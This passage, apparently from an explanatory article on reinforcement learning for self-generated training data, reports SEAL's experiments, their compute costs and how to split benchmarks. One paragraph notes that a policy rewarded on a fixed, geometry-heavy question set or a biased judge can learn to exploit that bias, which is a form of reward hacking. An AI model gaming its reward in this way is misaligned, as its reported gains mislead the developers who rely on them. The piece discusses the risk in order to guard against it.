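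Reinforcement learning needs many more rewards than this, but they can still be measured if each training run is small enough. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model, SEAL, to write its own training data. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read a passage from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions, and wrote a list of statements that follow from it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on those statements, and the reward was its accuracy when it answered the questions without seeing the passage.

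In each round of training, the model wrote five sets of statements for each of 50 passages. The team fine-tuned on every set three times with different random seeds and averaged the results to reduce noise. For each passage, they kept the set with the best average and trained the model to write more like it. They chose this simple method after finding GRPO, the algorithm used for DataChef, unstable in this setting.

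Accuracy on 200 new passages was 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passages alone and 39.7% after adding statements from the model before reinforcement learning. Two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%, about the same as the 46.3% from statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Zweiger and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on all 200 passages together, which is a useful check because the policy had been rewarded only for results on single passages. Accuracy was 43.8% with the policy's data, compared with 41.0% without reinforcement learning.

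The researchers noticed that training made the statements longer and more detailed, so they also tried asking for more in the prompt. Without any reinforcement learning, asking for a long list gave 49.3% accuracy, and asking the model to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%. A better prompt could therefore achieve as much as the original training did. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy with the rewriting prompt to 55.6%. With the long-list prompt, accuracy rose to 52.4% in the first round and fell to 51.8% in the second, a drop too small to interpret.

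A model can get worse at things its reward does not measure. SEAL's reward depended on questions about a single passage, and a model fine-tuned on a series of passages gradually forgot the earlier ones.

### The price of real scores

A round of SEAL involves 750 small training runs and takes about six hours on two H100 GPUs, which is just under a minute of GPU time per run. DataChef's verifier takes less than 10 GPU-seconds per recipe, and a full measurement in Structured Recipe Optimization takes about 1.2 GPU-hours. The GPU time needed for a real score therefore depends mostly on how much data the model trains on and how many questions it is tested on. SEAL's runs are short because each covers one passage, with about five questions. A recipe that produces 10,000 examples needs a much longer run before its benefit shows.

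A shorter run on a smaller model would use less compute, but its score would again be only a predictor of the full run's result. The same is true of any small model that stands in for a larger one, so measuring a 1.7-billion-parameter model removes predictor error only when the goal is a model of that size. Chen, Miao and colleagues note that small stand-in models inevitably introduce bias, which can be worth accepting if the compute saved allows more experiments.

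Real scores are also noisy. Reinforcement learning averages out a model's inconsistency between attempts, but not the bias from reusing a fixed set of questions. If the same 30 problems supply every reward and happen to include a lot of geometry, a policy can learn to write recipes full of geometry, just as it could learn to exploit a judge with a consistent bias. Drawing a fresh set of questions from a large pool for each recipe would turn most of that bias into noise, which averages out.

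A developer who uses real scores therefore needs separate questions for searching, choosing the final recipe and reporting the result. GSM8K is large enough to split three ways, since a third of its 1,319 questions would give a standard error of about 2 points. A third of AIME's 30 problems would give a standard error of about 14 points, so a developer using small benchmarks has to reserve whole benchmarks for each purpose.
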